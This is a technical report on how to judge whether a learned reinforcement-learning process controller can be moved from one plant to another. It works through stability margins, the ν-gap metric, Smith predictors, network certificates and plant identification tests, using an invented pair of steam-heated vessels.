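# What evidence justifies moving a learned controller to a different physical plant

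## Plants, controllers and the ways one plant differs from another

In process control, a plant is the physical equipment that a controller operates, such as a distillation column, cooling system or turbine, together with its sensors and actuators. A learned controller, or policy, chooses actions from measurements using a rule that is learned in training and then stays fixed. The training is usually reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Such a controller may work well on the plant it was developed for (the source plant) and badly on another plant of the same design (the target plant), because the two respond differently. Process engineers have long dealt with a version of this problem called model-plant mismatch, which is the difference between the response a model predicts and the plant's actual response. They developed their methods mostly for controllers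 with an explicit model or a few tuning parameters. A learned policy often has neither, and it is not clear how much engineers can prove about it with the same methods.

### Feedback control

When a controller regulates the temperature of a steam-heated vessel, an operator chooses the target temperature, called the set-point. A thermometer supplies the measurement, and a valve on the steam line is the actuator. The controller subtracts the measurement from the set-point to get the error, then uses the error to compute a new valve position. Moving the valve changes the steam flow and so the temperature, and the controller repeats the calculation with the new measurement. Engineers call this a closed loop because the effect of each action comes back to the controller as its next input.

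Stability, overshoot and speed are therefore properties of the controller and the plant together. Changing the plant changes the loop, even if the controller stays the same.

The workhorse of the process industries is the PI controller, short for proportional plus integral. With error e, it sets the actuator to

u(t) = u₀ + K [ e(t) + (1/T) ∫ e dt ]

where u₀ is the starting position, K is the controller's gain and T its integral time. The proportional part reacts to the error of the moment. The integral part keeps adding for as long as any error remains, which removes the small offset that proportional action alone would leave. Many loops add a derivative term, which reacts to how fast the error is changing, and the name becomes PID. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems that also sells alternatives to PID, describes it as unable to handle weather or changes in feed composition.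 That is too strong, since integral action does cancel a slow, steady disturbance, but a fast one can outrun it. A PI controller contains no plant model. It does have just two numbers, and an engineer who knows how the plant responds can calculate from them how the loop will behave.

Model predictive control (MPC) puts the plant model inside the controller. Instrumentation.co.za, a trade magazine, describes the industrial version as control of several variables at once, based on predictions from models of how the plant responds. At each step, the controller uses the model and the latest measurements to predict the plant's behaviour over the next minutes or hours under many possible sequences of actions. From the sequences that keep every variable within its limits, it picks the one with the lowest value of its objective function. It applies only the first action, then repeats the calculation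 at the next step. MPC often sits above a layer of PI loops and sends them their set-points. An engineer moving it to a new plant can open the model, read the assumed response and compare it with a test. The engineer can also read the limits, which are separate numbers that anyone with access can change.

A learned policy usually offers nothing of the kind. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks to balance a pendulum on a motorised cart. The controller that they installed in the laboratory was

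V = 10 ( b₃ + W₃ max(0, b₂ + W₂ max(0, b₁ + W₁ z)) )

where V is the motor voltage, z holds the positions and velocities of the cart and the pendulum, and the W and b are the network's weights and biases, 561 numbers in all. None of the 561 is a mass, a length or a friction coefficient. Those quantities shaped the weights during training and appear nowhere in the result. The same goes for the limits. The reward was 1 for every time step in which the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pendulum within 0.2 radians of upright, and 0 otherwise, so the 0.2 metres influenced the weights but is not a setting that anyone can later change to 0.15.

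Xu and Tran trained one policy to balance a pendulum on a cart using detailed equations for their apparatus, and another, with the same network layout, using a simplified linear model without friction. Both balanced the pendulum in simulation. The policy from the simplified model also balanced it when simulated on the detailed equations, although a slightly larger swing took the cart past its limit. On the real apparatus, that policy failed in three of five runs and shook throughout the other two. The policy from the detailed model worked without retuning and recovered from taps that moved the pendulum by up to about 14 degrees. This evidence comes from a few runs on one pendulum, which falls over without control, whereas most process plants are stable. Still, the two networks differ only in their weights, and nobody could have told from reading those weights which policy suited the apparatus.

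Some learned controllers include a learned model of the plant, so an engineer can at least compare the model's predictions with measurements. More often, the controller is only a policy, which is harder to assess because it provides no such predictions.

### How nominally identical plants differ

When an operator opens the steam valve by a fixed amount and leaves it there, three numbers describe how the temperature responds in a simple plant. The gain is the final temperature change per unit of valve movement. The dead time is the delay before the temperature starts to change. The time constant is how long the temperature then takes to complete about 63 per cent of its total change. A larger valve raises the gain. Fouling on a heating surface lowers the gain and can lengthen the time constant.

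Some differences between plants come from the instruments and have little to do with the process. If one plant's thermometer sits 24 metres further down a pipe in which the liquid moves at 0.2 metres per second, its dead time is two minutes longer, and the difference grows when the flow slows. Differences in scaling are harder to notice. Controllers often work in per cent of a sensor's range, so the same warming produces a reading 1.6 times as large on a sensor with a range of 100 degrees as on one with a range of 160 degrees. The plant's effective gain is therefore 60 per cent higher with the first sensor, though the steam and the vessel are the same. Valves can also differ in stiction, the static friction that holds a valve stem in place until enough force builds up to make it jump. A plant with a sticky valve does not respond to small commands and over-responds to slightly larger ones,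 so no single gain describes its behaviour.

Plants also differ in the disturbances that reach them from outside. One site may have colder winters, or share its steam supply with a neighbour that draws on it without warning. Feedstock varies between sites and between deliveries. Yokogawa says that even model-based advanced control fails to adapt to large changes in material composition, changes to machinery and rapid vaporisation. Operating limits differ too, because one plant may have a smaller pump, a lower pressure rating or a tighter product specification. A change of limits doesn't alter how the plant responds, but it can still make a policy unacceptable, since the best way to run the old plant may have been to stay close to a limit that is different on the new one.

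Which differences between plants are harmless depends on the controller, so a list made for one controller can mislead an engineer working with another. Xu and Tran ranked twelve physical parameters by how strongly each affected the simulated closed loop, for one policy that failed in the laboratory and one that worked. Friction on the cart, which they suspect was a main cause of the failures, ranked fifth for the failed policy and ninth for the successful one. A motor constant supplied by the manufacturer ranked second for the failed policy and fifth for the successful one. The pendulum's length ranked sixth for the failed policy and first for the successful one.

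### Plants A and B

A small invented example makes the problem concrete. Plants A and B are both steam-heated vessels, and each has one valve and one temperature reading, both in per cent of range. If the valve moves by Δu, the reading does nothing during the dead time θ and then follows

y(t) = G Δu ( 1 − e^(−(t−θ)/τ) )

where G is the plant's gain and τ its time constant. The lower rows of the table give the change in the reading after someone opens the valve by 5 points.

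| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1 | 1.6 |
| Time constant | 10 min | 10 min |
| Dead time | 2 min | 4 min |
| Change after 3 min | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change after 12 min | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Final change | 5 | 8 |

For the first six and a half minutes B looks like the more sluggish plant. After that it overtakes A and keeps going.

The policy comes from plant A and, near the set-point, behaves like a PI controller with gain 2.5 and integral time 10 minutes. A learned policy can behave this way because a network like Xu and Tran's consists of many linear pieces joined together. Within one piece, a policy that receives the error and the accumulated error as inputs can match a PI controller exactly. Further from the set-point, other pieces apply and the PI description no longer holds.

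If the temperature suddenly drops to 2 points below the set-point, the policy opens the valve by 5 points at once and by another half point for every minute that the error persists. On plant A the reading starts to respond after two minutes, when the valve is 6 points further open than before. That would eventually raise the temperature by 6 points if the valve stayed there. On plant B the reading takes four minutes to respond, and by then the valve has opened by 7 points, enough to raise the temperature by 11.2 points. Both rises are much larger than the 2 points needed, so the policy has to cut most of the added steam while the temperature climbs. It does so in time on plant A, and the loop settles, but on plant B each correction is too large and too late, so the oscillation slowly grows.

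### Four claims that redeployment needs

"The policy works on plant B" bundles together several claims, and evidence for one of them can be worthless for another.

**The loop is stable.** After a disturbance, the plant returns towards its set-point instead of swinging ever more widely. Stability is a claim about all later time, so it is hard to establish by watching. In one of Xu and Tran's runs with the poor policy, the pendulum seemed well balanced for 15 seconds, but then the cart drifted further and further from the centre until it left the track at almost 30 seconds.

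**Limits are respected.** A stable loop can still exceed a limit, for example if the temperature overshoots the set-point far enough to open a relief valve before it settles. Conversely, a hard stop on the control valve may keep a badly oscillating loop within its limits.

**Performance is adequate.** On a plant that settles by itself, a policy that never moves the valve is stable but useless. In two of the poor pendulum runs, the pendulum stayed upright for more than 40 seconds, but the motor jerked back and forth throughout, which would wear out the actuator in a factory. The standard for adequate performance depends on the alternative, usually the existing controller or an experienced operator.

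**Failures are caught.** Sensors drift, valves stick, the feed changes, and any of the other claims can stop being true after a year. Something outside the policy has to detect this and hand control to a fallback in time. A good detector limits the damage from a wrong judgement about the policy, although it does not improve the policy itself.

### Moving the weights or retraining the algorithm

Saying that a learned controller "has been used at several plants" can mean two things. Engineers may have copied the trained weights unchanged from plant A to plant B, or they may have run the same learning algorithm again for plant B and installed the new weights. In the second case, the plants share an algorithm but not weights, so the success of the weights at plant A is only indirect evidence about those at plant B.

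Most publicly documented cases involve retraining the controller for each plant. Yokogawa (2023) launched a service for its edge controllers, small computers installed close to the equipment, that lets customers create their own control models with Yokogawa's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). According to Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service*, the customer first creates a simulator by system identification (fitting a model to recorded inputs and outputs) and then trains the controller on it. The standard tool handles one input and one output; anything larger needs a separate consultation. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October of that year that several FKDPP agents were running at Fadhili, a gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that the company built a simulator of that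 plant, trained the agents on it and evaluated them before connecting them to the control system.

Engineers use these simulators because reinforcement learning needs many trials, and each trial on a real process carries operational risk and cost, as an article in PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) points out. Retraining replaces the mismatch between plant A and plant B with a mismatch between plant B and its simulator. The new mismatch is probably smaller, and engineers can work on it, but they still have to measure it. The new weights also start with no operating hours.

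A controller with fixed weights is sometimes used on a plant that has changed. Oil Review Middle East's *ENEOS Materials chemical plant adopts Yokogawa's autonomous control AI* reports that an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan kept using the same control model after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. This is evidence that the model tolerates some change, but it is weaker evidence about a different plant, because a modified plant keeps most of its equipment and has the same climate and feed.

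One compromise is to leave the weights unchanged and divide the policy's valve movements by 1.6. This would correct for plant B's higher gain but not its longer dead time, and an engineer would still have to measure plant B first to find the divisor.

Choosing between copying and retraining a controller has recently become an ordinary commercial decision. Yokogawa (2025) said in June 2025 that the next generation of CENTUM, its control system for running whole refineries, power stations and waterworks, would let FKDPP take over work from operators. The company defines this kind of AI as capable of "autonomously responding to unexperienced situations to a certain extent". That product, CENTUM R7.02, went on sale on 19 November 2026 with AI functions as standard, as Yokogawa had announced two days earlier in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) (roughly, "CENTUM R7.02, with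 support for AI control and an AI estimation function, developed and released").

The fullest account of how it works is *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), from the French news site Le Fil IA. Software agents write and publish the site's articles without a human reading them first, so the details deserve some caution. According to the article, the learned controller is a block inside the same field controller that runs the ordinary loops, and operators watch it from their usual screens as they would a PID loop. The model is trained on a simulator, and the plant's operator evaluates it before putting it into service. It is meant for work that neither PID nor advanced control has managed to automate and that experienced staff still do by hand.

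By its own count, Yokogawa has supplied about 31,000 CENTUM systems in 120 countries over more than fifty years (AZoRobotics, *Yokogawa to Release OpreX Universal Autonomous Control System R1.01*, 2026). Many of those systems will never run a learned controller, but an owner with two similar columns, both running R7.02, could save by training one controller and installing it on both.

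## How much plant difference a fixed controller can tolerate

Anyone who copies a policy from plant A to plant B needs to know how far B can differ from A before the loop becomes unstable. If the controller and the plant are both linear, meaning that doubling the input always doubles the response, this limit can be calculated exactly, which takes a few lines of algebra for the example plants.

### The exact limit in the example

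Engineers describe a linear component by its transfer function, a formula in a variable s. Substituting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the component's effect on a sine wave of frequency ω: how much it enlarges or shrinks the wave, and how far it delays it. A plant like A or B, with gain k and dead time θ, has the transfer function k e^(−θs)/(10s + 1). The policy near the set-point is 2.5 (10s + 1)/(10s), which is its PI rule in this notation. A signal that travels once around the loop passes through both, so the two multiply:

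L(s) = 0.25 k e^(−θs)/s

The factor 10s + 1 cancels because the policy's integral time and the plants' time constant are both 10 minutes.

The loop is on the edge of instability when some wave returns from its trip at the same size and in step with itself, since it can then keep going forever. The controller subtracts the measurement from the set-point, which already turns the wave upside down. The wave is therefore back in step if the rest of the loop delays it by another half cycle, or π radians. The 1/s delays every wave by a quarter cycle, and together with the constants it scales the wave by 0.25k/ω. The dead time adds a delay of ωθ and leaves the size alone. The wave that keeps its size has the frequency ω = 0.25k, and its total delay is π/2 + 0.25kθ. The loop is stable exactly when this is less than π, which means

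kθ < 2π ≈ 6.28

Plant A has kθ = 2. A plant with B's gain and A's dead time (the gain-only plant) has kθ = 3.2, and one with A's gain and B's dead time (the delay-only plant) has kθ = 4. Both are stable. Plant B has kθ = 6.4 and is barely unstable. Its swings grow by about 5 per cent in each sixteen-minute cycle and take about three and a half hours to double, so someone who watched for only the first hour might well approve it.

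Engineers have traditionally described a loop's tolerance with a gain margin and a delay margin. On plant A, the gain could rise to 3.14 or the dead time to 6.28 minutes. Plant B's gain of 1.6 and dead time of 4 minutes are each well within these limits. But each limit holds only if the other quantity stays the same, so an engineer who checked them one at a time would approve a plant that oscillates.

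Dividing the policy's valve movements by 1.6 would bring plant B's product down to 4, the same as for the delay-only plant.

### Bounding a difference of unknown form

All this relies on B having the same form as A, with only two numbers changed. A real plant may also have an extra lag in its valve or a second vessel that nobody modelled. FBSwiki's *Robust Performance*, which summarises a chapter of a control textbook, separates uncertainty about a model's parameters from dynamics that the model omits. For omitted dynamics, engineers usually bound the size of the difference between model and plant instead of describing it.

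Write the new plant as P₂ = P₁(1 + Δ), where Δ is the relative error at each frequency. Let T = L/(1 + L), calculated with the old plant, be the closed loop's response to its set-point. If both plants are stable by themselves and the controller stabilises P₁, the small-gain condition guarantees that it also stabilises P₂ provided that

|T(jω) Δ(jω)| < 1 at every frequency.

T is near 1 for slow waves, which the loop follows closely, and falls towards zero for fast ones, which it barely responds to. The relative error therefore has to stay below about 100 per cent at low frequencies but can be much larger at high ones. This is useful in practice because models usually get fast behaviour wrong.

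For the gain-only plant, Δ is 0.6 at every frequency. T never exceeds 1 on plant A, so the product never exceeds 0.6 and the gain-only plant passes. For the delay-only plant, Δ starts at zero and grows to 2, but T has fallen by then, so the product peaks at 0.75 and this plant also passes. For plant B, the product peaks at 1.06, so it fails. All three verdicts happen to agree with the exact calculation.

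They need not agree. A plant with A's dead time and a gain of 2.2 has kθ = 4.4 and is comfortably stable, yet Δ is 1.2 and the condition fails. A lecture in NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025) explains that the condition is still exact in the sense that, whenever it fails, the proof constructs a perturbation of the permitted size that makes the loop unstable. That perturbation may not resemble any plant anyone would build. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* warns that the condition can be very conservative because it ignores any structure in the uncertainty. For instance, it cannot take into account that two plants differ only in gain.

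### The ν-gap and the margin b

The relative-error form also breaks down if one plant is stable by itself and the other is not. Lanzon and Papageorgiou (2009) recount how researchers got past this. Keith Glover noticed that the small-gain theorem, due to George Zames, also holds for a wider class of differences if one adds a condition on the number of unstable poles and zeros (roughly, on how many unstable modes are involved). Glenn Vinnicombe built on this to define a distance between plants, the ν-gap. For plants with one input and one output it is

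δ(P₁, P₂) = the maximum over ω of |P₁ − P₂| / √((1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |P₂|²))

The measure of plant difference runs from 0 for identical plants to 1. Its denominator gives less weight to differences at frequencies where both plants respond strongly, because feedback corrects for them. Where both respond weakly, the numerator is small anyway. The measure therefore mostly reflects differences in the middle range, where the response is about as large as the input.

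The ν-gap between two plants can be quite different from what an engineer would guess by watching them. MathWorks' *gapmetric*, the manual page for a widely used ν-gap program, compares 1/(s − 0.001), which drifts away without control, with 1/(s + 0.001), which doesn't. Their ν-gap is only 0.002, and the same simple controller stabilises both with nearly identical results. The page then compares 50/(s + 50) with the same plant followed by an extra lag of an eighth of a second. Both are stable and settle at the same value, but their ν-gap is 0.61.

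The formula applies only under a condition on winding numbers, which developed from Glover's count. For two stable plants, if the curve traced by P₂(jω) P₁(−jω) as ω runs through all frequencies goes around the point −1, the ν-gap is 1, whatever the formula gives. The condition is easy to forget because the formula gives a plausible number even when the condition fails. Plants A and B satisfy the condition.

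The other ingredient is a stability margin for the controller C on the old plant:

b = the minimum over ω of |1 + P₁C| / √((1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |C|²))

with b = 0 if the loop is unstable. Its inverse has a direct meaning, according to MathWorks: it is the signal gain from disturbances at the plant's input and output to the input and output of the controller. On plant A the policy has b ≈ 0.227, so the loop magnifies such disturbances by a factor of at most 4.4.

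The theorem is then short. If C stabilises P₁ and δ(P₁, P₂) < b, then C also stabilises P₂, and the margin b₂ on the new plant satisfies

arcsin b₂ ≥ arcsin b − arcsin δ(P₁, P₂)

Here are the results for the example, next to those of the other two methods.

| | Gain-only plant | Delay-only plant | Plant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| kθ (stable below 6.28) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Peak of the small-gain product (passes below 1) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.06 |
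| ν-gap from plant A (passes below 0.227) | 0.231 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The theorem certifies the delay-only plant and guarantees a remaining margin of at least 0.047. The actual margin is 0.11, so the worst magnification of disturbances is about 9, against a guaranteed ceiling of about 21. The theorem therefore guarantees more than stability, but few operators would want a loop that magnifies disturbances ninefold.

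The gain-only plant is further from instability than the delay-only plant, but its ν-gap is larger and the theorem does not certify it. This happens because the theorem compares the largest difference at any frequency with the smallest margin at any frequency, even if the two occur at very different frequencies. The gain-only plant differs most from A for waves with a period of about 80 minutes, while the policy's margin is smallest for waves of about 11 minutes. At 80 minutes, the expression for b is 0.60, well above the difference of 0.231.

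So the test is sufficient but not necessary. Munser, Hempel and colleagues (2020), in *Prototypical Description and Controller Design for a Set of Systems*, state it as an "if and only if" for a single controller, but the gain-only plant is a counterexample. A correct two-way version applies to all controllers at once. As Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026) quote it in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, every controller whose margin on P₁ exceeds some number β stabilises P₂ if and only if the ν-gap is at most β. Some controller other than the policy, with a margin above 0.227 on plant A, would therefore fail on the gain-only plant.

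### The result depends on the units

The formulas for b and the ν-gap contain terms like 1 + |P|², which add a pure number to a squared gain. Both values therefore change with the units of measurement, although stability does not.

So far the temperature has been in per cent of range. If the thermometer covers 380 degrees and the engineer works in degrees instead, the plant's gain is multiplied by 3.8 and the policy's gain is divided by 3.8, so L is unchanged. But b rises to 0.42, the gain-only plant's ν-gap stays at 0.23, and the delay-only plant's rises to 0.56. The gain-only plant now passes and the delay-only plant fails, which reverses the earlier verdicts. With a thermometer that covers 110 degrees, b is 0.245 and the two ν-gaps are 0.23 and 0.20, so both plants pass. Plant B fails in all these units, as it must.

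A pass in any units is a valid proof, because the choice of units doesn't change how the equipment behaves. An engineer may therefore legitimately search for units that produce a pass. MathWorks goes further and says that robust design with these metrics requires weighting functions, which act like units that vary with frequency. An engineer can't conclude much from the statement that two plants are 0.2 apart on its own.

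### Estimating the gap from experiments

Calculating the ν-gap requires the transfer functions of both plants, but nobody moving a policy to a new plant knows its transfer function exactly. Engineers usually first estimate parameters such as gain and dead time from plant tests. Guerrero and colleagues skip that step and estimate the ν-gap directly from inputs and outputs.

Their method applies the same input signal to both plants (or to the new plant and a model of the old one) and splits the recorded signals into frequencies. At each frequency it calculates the expression inside the ν-gap formula. The next input then puts more of its energy at the frequencies where that expression was large. After many rounds, almost all the energy is at the frequency where the plants differ most, and the difference there is the ν-gap estimate. Checking the winding condition requires data from all frequencies,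 so the program does this after the first ten rounds, while the input still covers a broad range of them.

They tested this on simulated gas turbines, with fuel valve position as input and generated power as output. In one test, the nominal plant was a model identified from a 162-megawatt turbine, and the true plant was a model of a 172-megawatt unit. The average estimate over 100 noisy simulations settled near the correct value of 0.2172 after about 60 rounds. Another test compared two General Electric turbines, the 9F (about 294 megawatts) and the 6F (about 88 megawatts), and the average settled at the correct value of 0.3323 after about 100 rounds. For a textbook pair in which one plant had 1.8 times the gain of the other and one extra time step of delay, the formula gave 0.9308, but the program stopped because it detected that the winding condition failed.

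The 9F and 6F are close to the case this report considers, because engineers have tuned one unit and would like to use the same settings on the other. Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the 9F's controller may also suit the 6F. They rightly add that a guarantee would require the controller's margin b on the 9F to exceed 0.3323. They did not calculate b for any controller, so the experiment does not establish that guarantee.

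The test is also long. Each round used 9,000 samples at intervals of 0.05 seconds, or seven and a half minutes, so 100 rounds would take twelve and a half hours of moving the fuel valve on each turbine. Plant B, with its ten-minute time constant, responds far more slowly than a turbine's fuel system, so an equivalent test would take much longer, and an operator is unlikely to tolerate it. Both turbines in the study were linear models, so the results don't show how the estimate behaves with a sticky valve.

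An owner with many similar plants could instead ask how likely a controller is to stabilise a new one. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (Renganathan, 2025) treats the new plant as a random draw from a known distribution and bounds the probability that a given controller stabilises it. The paper uses the older gap metric, which is never smaller than the ν-gap. In its example, the margin was 0.7071 and the average gap was 0.3032, and the theorem guaranteed stability with a probability of at least 0.5561. Of 10,000 simulated plants, 97.77 per cent had a gap below the margin, so the guarantee was correct but too low to justify starting up a plant.

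A sampling test in the same paper does better. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Draw N plants at random, calculate each one's gap from the nominal plant, and compare the largest with b. If the largest is smaller than b, the controller stabilises at least a fraction 1 − ε of all plants in the distribution, with confidence 1 − β, provided that

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

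Covering 95 per cent of plants with 99 per cent confidence requires N = 90 sampled plants. In Renganathan's simulation, the largest gap was 0.7019, below the margin of 0.8944, so the controller passed. When the plants' parameter varied twice as widely, some sampled plants were unstable on their own and had a gap of 1, so the controller could no longer be certified.

Hardly anyone owns 90 columns of the same design, so in practice the 90 draws would come from a simulator, and the 95 per cent figure would apply to the range of plants it simulates. Plant B may fall outside that range. Even if it falls inside, a policy that works on 95 per cent of those plants may still fail on plant B.

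Other researchers use the ν-gap to sort plants, not to guarantee that a particular controller will work. Munser and colleagues calculated the distances between 80 linear systems, grouped them into five clusters and set out to design one controller per cluster, which is a sensible way to decide how many policies a fleet needs. Sorocky, Zhou and Schoellig (2020), in *Experience Selection Using Dynamics Similarity for Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning Between Robots*, estimated a similar distance between quadrotors (drones with four propellers) from simple periodic flights. They used it to choose which drone's learned model to transfer to another. The best choice improved tracking by 62 per cent compared with a poor one. The receiving drone kept learning in flight, so it could improve even after a mediocre match, whereas a policy with frozen weights cannot. In the example, the delay-only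 plant is closer to A than the gain-only plant is, but it is also closer to instability, which suggests some caution about ranking plants by distance.

### Why the theorem does not cover a network

The formula for b contains C, the controller's transfer function, but a neural network has no transfer function. A linear controller turns a sine wave into another sine wave of the same frequency, and doubling the input doubles the output. A network distorts the wave, and its effective gain depends on the wave's amplitude and the value it is centred on. Wafi (2026) states in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* that one therefore can't evaluate the margin by substituting the network for the linear controller.

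The same paper simulates how a fixed policy performs as the plant becomes less like the one it was trained on. The simulated plant had a gain of 3.8, a time constant of 156 seconds and a valve with stiction. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning on a version of the plant without any delay. Its inputs were the output, the error and the accumulated error, much like those of the policy in the running example. The weights then stayed fixed while the delay rose in steps from 5 to 300 seconds.

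| Delay (s) | ν-gap from the delay-free plant |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 25 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.81 |
| 300 | 0.96 |

The policy worked for delays below about 20 seconds and did worse beyond that. So the ν-gap rises as the policy deteriorates, which is reassuring, but nothing in the table reveals that the trouble starts around 20 seconds. Wafi also reports a "benchmark robustness quantity" of 0.7917 from the original version of the study and refuses to treat it as a margin for the policy. That is wise. Anyone who did would have certified a delay of 50 seconds, well past the point where tracking had begun to suffer. (Poor tracking and instability are different failures, so this would not strictly refute the certificate, but it would be little comfort to the operator.)

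When Wafi changed the plant to one that is unstable without control, the ν-gap at a delay of 10 seconds rose from 0.21 to 0.49, and the policy did worse than on the stable plant with the same delay. The classical controllers in the comparison also did worse as the delay grew, and some of their responses diverged at 300 seconds. Fixed controllers in general have this weakness, and the policy's particular disadvantage is that nobody can calculate how much plant difference it can tolerate.

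### Removing the delay instead of tolerating it

Wafi's paper is mainly about avoiding this problem with a Smith predictor, a device from the 1950s that runs two copies of a plant model beside the controller, one with the dead time and one without. The predictor takes the measurement, subtracts the output of the delayed copy and adds the output of the undelayed one. If the model is perfect, the policy receives feedback as if the plant had no dead time, though the real temperature still responds late. In the simulations, the predictor greatly reduced the effect of the delay, even on the plant that was unstable by itself.

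With the predictor in place, the loop has to tolerate only the error in the assumed dead time. For a linear controller on a plant that is stable by itself, Wafi derives a sufficient condition for stability from the small-gain theorem: the dead-time error multiplied by the peak of |ωT₀(jω)| is below 1, where T₀ is the closed-loop response without the delay. This assumes that the rest of the model is right.

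When the predictor is set to plant B's gain, time constant and dead time, the undelayed loop is 0.4/s, the peak is 0.4, and the condition allows a dead-time error of up to 2.5 minutes. The policy that oscillated on plant B is then stable there with its weights unchanged, at least near the set-point, for any true dead time between 1.5 and 6.5 minutes. The predictor requires a model of plant B, and the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy. For plants that are unstable without control, the theorem gives no guarantee, regardless of simulation results.

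### Certificates for the network itself

The simplest way to apply linear theory to a network is to linearise the network, replacing it near an operating point with the linear controller that best matches it there. For the example policy, the match is exact within one linear piece. The margin b, the ν-gap theorem and the limit kθ < 6.28 then all apply, but only for disturbances too small to push the policy into another piece.

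Because of that restriction, the theorem can miss instability at larger errors. If the piece that handles them reacts twice as strongly, the limit there falls to kθ < 3.14. Plant A, with kθ = 2, is still stable, so the problem would not have appeared at the source. The delay-only plant, with kθ = 4, is unstable in that piece, even though the theorem guarantees stability near the set-point. Small disturbances on that plant would die out, but a large one could set off growing swings. Repeating the linear calculation for every piece the policy is likely to visit is a quick and effective way to find such problems. It does not prove that the loop is stable, though, because a loop that is stable within each piece can still be unstable when it switches between them.

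A Lipschitz bound is a single number for the whole network that limits how much its output can change per unit of change in its inputs. One can calculate it from the weights, but the result is usually a good deal larger than necessary. Wafi gives a test that uses the bound to prove stability for constant delays of any length and disturbances of any size. The test requires a plant that is stable by itself and a policy that reads the plant's full state and has no integral action.

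The test permits only weak control. For a plant with a single time constant, it requires the plant's gain times the Lipschitz bound to be less than 1. The example policy multiplies the error by 2.5, so it fails even on plant A, where it works well. A policy weak enough to pass would leave more than half of any steady disturbance uncorrected. This is to be expected, because a controller that is safe with an infinite delay can hardly depend on feedback arriving in time.

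Quadratic-constraint methods, which Wafi mentions as tools for analysing loops with a fixed neural network, use more of what is known about the network. For example, a common type of neuron outputs y = max(0, x), so y is never negative, y is never less than x, and y(y − x) is always zero. The analysis replaces each neuron's exact function with constraints like these. A computer then searches for a quantity, similar to stored energy, that decreases over time for every signal consistent with the constraints and the plant's equations. If it finds one, the loop settles from any starting point within a region that the calculation also supplies. Uncertainty about the plant can be added as another constraint, so a single proof of stability may cover a family of plants.

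Among these methods, this one comes closest to a proof about a learned policy on a new plant. But a failed search is inconclusive, because the loop may be unstable or the constraints may have been too loose. The search also takes a lot of computation for large networks, so a small policy like Xu and Tran's is a much more promising candidate than a large one with inputs from hundreds of sensors.

All of these calculations require a description of the target plant. Even a rigorously proved certificate for gains between 0.9 and 1.3 doesn't support moving the controller to plant B without evidence that plant B's gain is in that range.

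## Testing the new plant before the controller acts

Engineers who install model predictive control (MPC) have to measure the plant's response first, because the controller needs a model of it. A learned policy can run without this step, but skipping it would be unwise, because the owner can't check the stability limit kθ < 6.28 without knowing k and θ. The MPC routine for finding them needs little change. In *MPC*, a review of industrial practice, Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou describe the usual sequence as a pretest, the plant test, modelling and then commissioning.

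### Instruments, valves and existing loops

The pretest is meant to find faults that would spoil all later work. Darby and colleagues list badly sized or sticking valves, faulty instruments and poorly placed sensors as typical examples.

The easiest check is whether the new plant responds to the control signal in the same direction as the old one. With the controller disconnected, an engineer raises the signal to the steam valve by a few percentage points and watches whether the temperature rises. Some valves open when their signal increases and others close. If the new plant's valve works the opposite way from the old one's, the policy will respond to a cold vessel by shutting off the steam, and every correction will enlarge the error. A PID controller has a setting to reverse its response, but a network doesn't, so the engineer has to reverse the signal outside it.

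To check the scaling, the engineer compares the reading with a calibrated thermometer at two temperatures. If a different sensor range caused all of plant B's extra gain, converting the readings to the old scale would remove it without changing the equipment. The policy may also add up the error wrongly if it trained on a reading every ten seconds and the new control system supplies one a minute.

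Darby and colleagues say that engineers must correct valve stiction above about 2 per cent. The example policy moves the valve by 2.5 points for each point of error, so an error below 0.8 points produces a command to move less than 2 points. A valve with 2 per cent stiction would not respond until the integral part had built up, and would then jump, probably too far. The loop could therefore cycle even on a plant with a comfortably low kθ.

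When the policy sends set-points to PI loops instead of moving valves directly, those loops are part of the plant it controls. Engineers should tune them before the test, because retuning them later would change the response they measured.

### Moving the plant on purpose

An engineer can't learn a plant's gain unless its inputs move. Input movement rich enough to reveal how the plant responds is called excitation. In a step test, the classic form of excitation, an engineer moves one input, waits for the plant to settle, then moves the next. This is easy to follow by eye but very slow. According to Zhu's *New Developments in Industrial MPC Identification* (2002), a step test of a large refinery unit takes 15 to 20 days around the clock, and the analysis can take another two weeks.

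A faster test moves several inputs at once. Each input jumps between two values at irregular times that a computer picks in advance. Because these pseudo-random signals are unrelated, software can work out which input caused which response. Short pulses reveal the dead time and the fast part of the response, while long ones reveal the gain. Darby and colleagues suggest pulses between 10 and 125 per cent of the plant's settling time, averaging a third. The pulses should be large enough to overcome stiction and to give a signal at least six times the noise. Plant B settles in about 45 minutes, so its pulses would last from about 5 minutes to just under an hour, and a day of testing would contain about a hundred.

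Zhu reports that engineers tried both methods on one crude unit, which makes the first split of crude oil into fractions. The MPC controller performed poorly with a model built from 14 days of single steps. Two pseudo-random tests of two days each, covering 13 of the 19 inputs, produced models good enough to commission the controller in two weeks. This is only one unit, and Zhu's company sells the software for the faster test, but Darby and colleagues also report that industry is moving towards automatic tests of several inputs.

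A test can seriously disrupt production. Zhu describes a deethanizer, a distillation column that separates ethane and lighter gases from heavier ones. One tray temperature had to stay within a range of 6 degrees. During a 55-hour test with the loops open, it varied by about 20 degrees, an operator had to step in, and the column later flooded. The engineers removed the data from the flooded period and fitted models to the rest, but the resulting controller performed poorly. They then repeated the test with an existing PI controller regulating the tray temperature, and added the test signal to its set-point. The temperature stayed within 7 degrees for 53 hours, and the controller built from the new data went into service smoothly.

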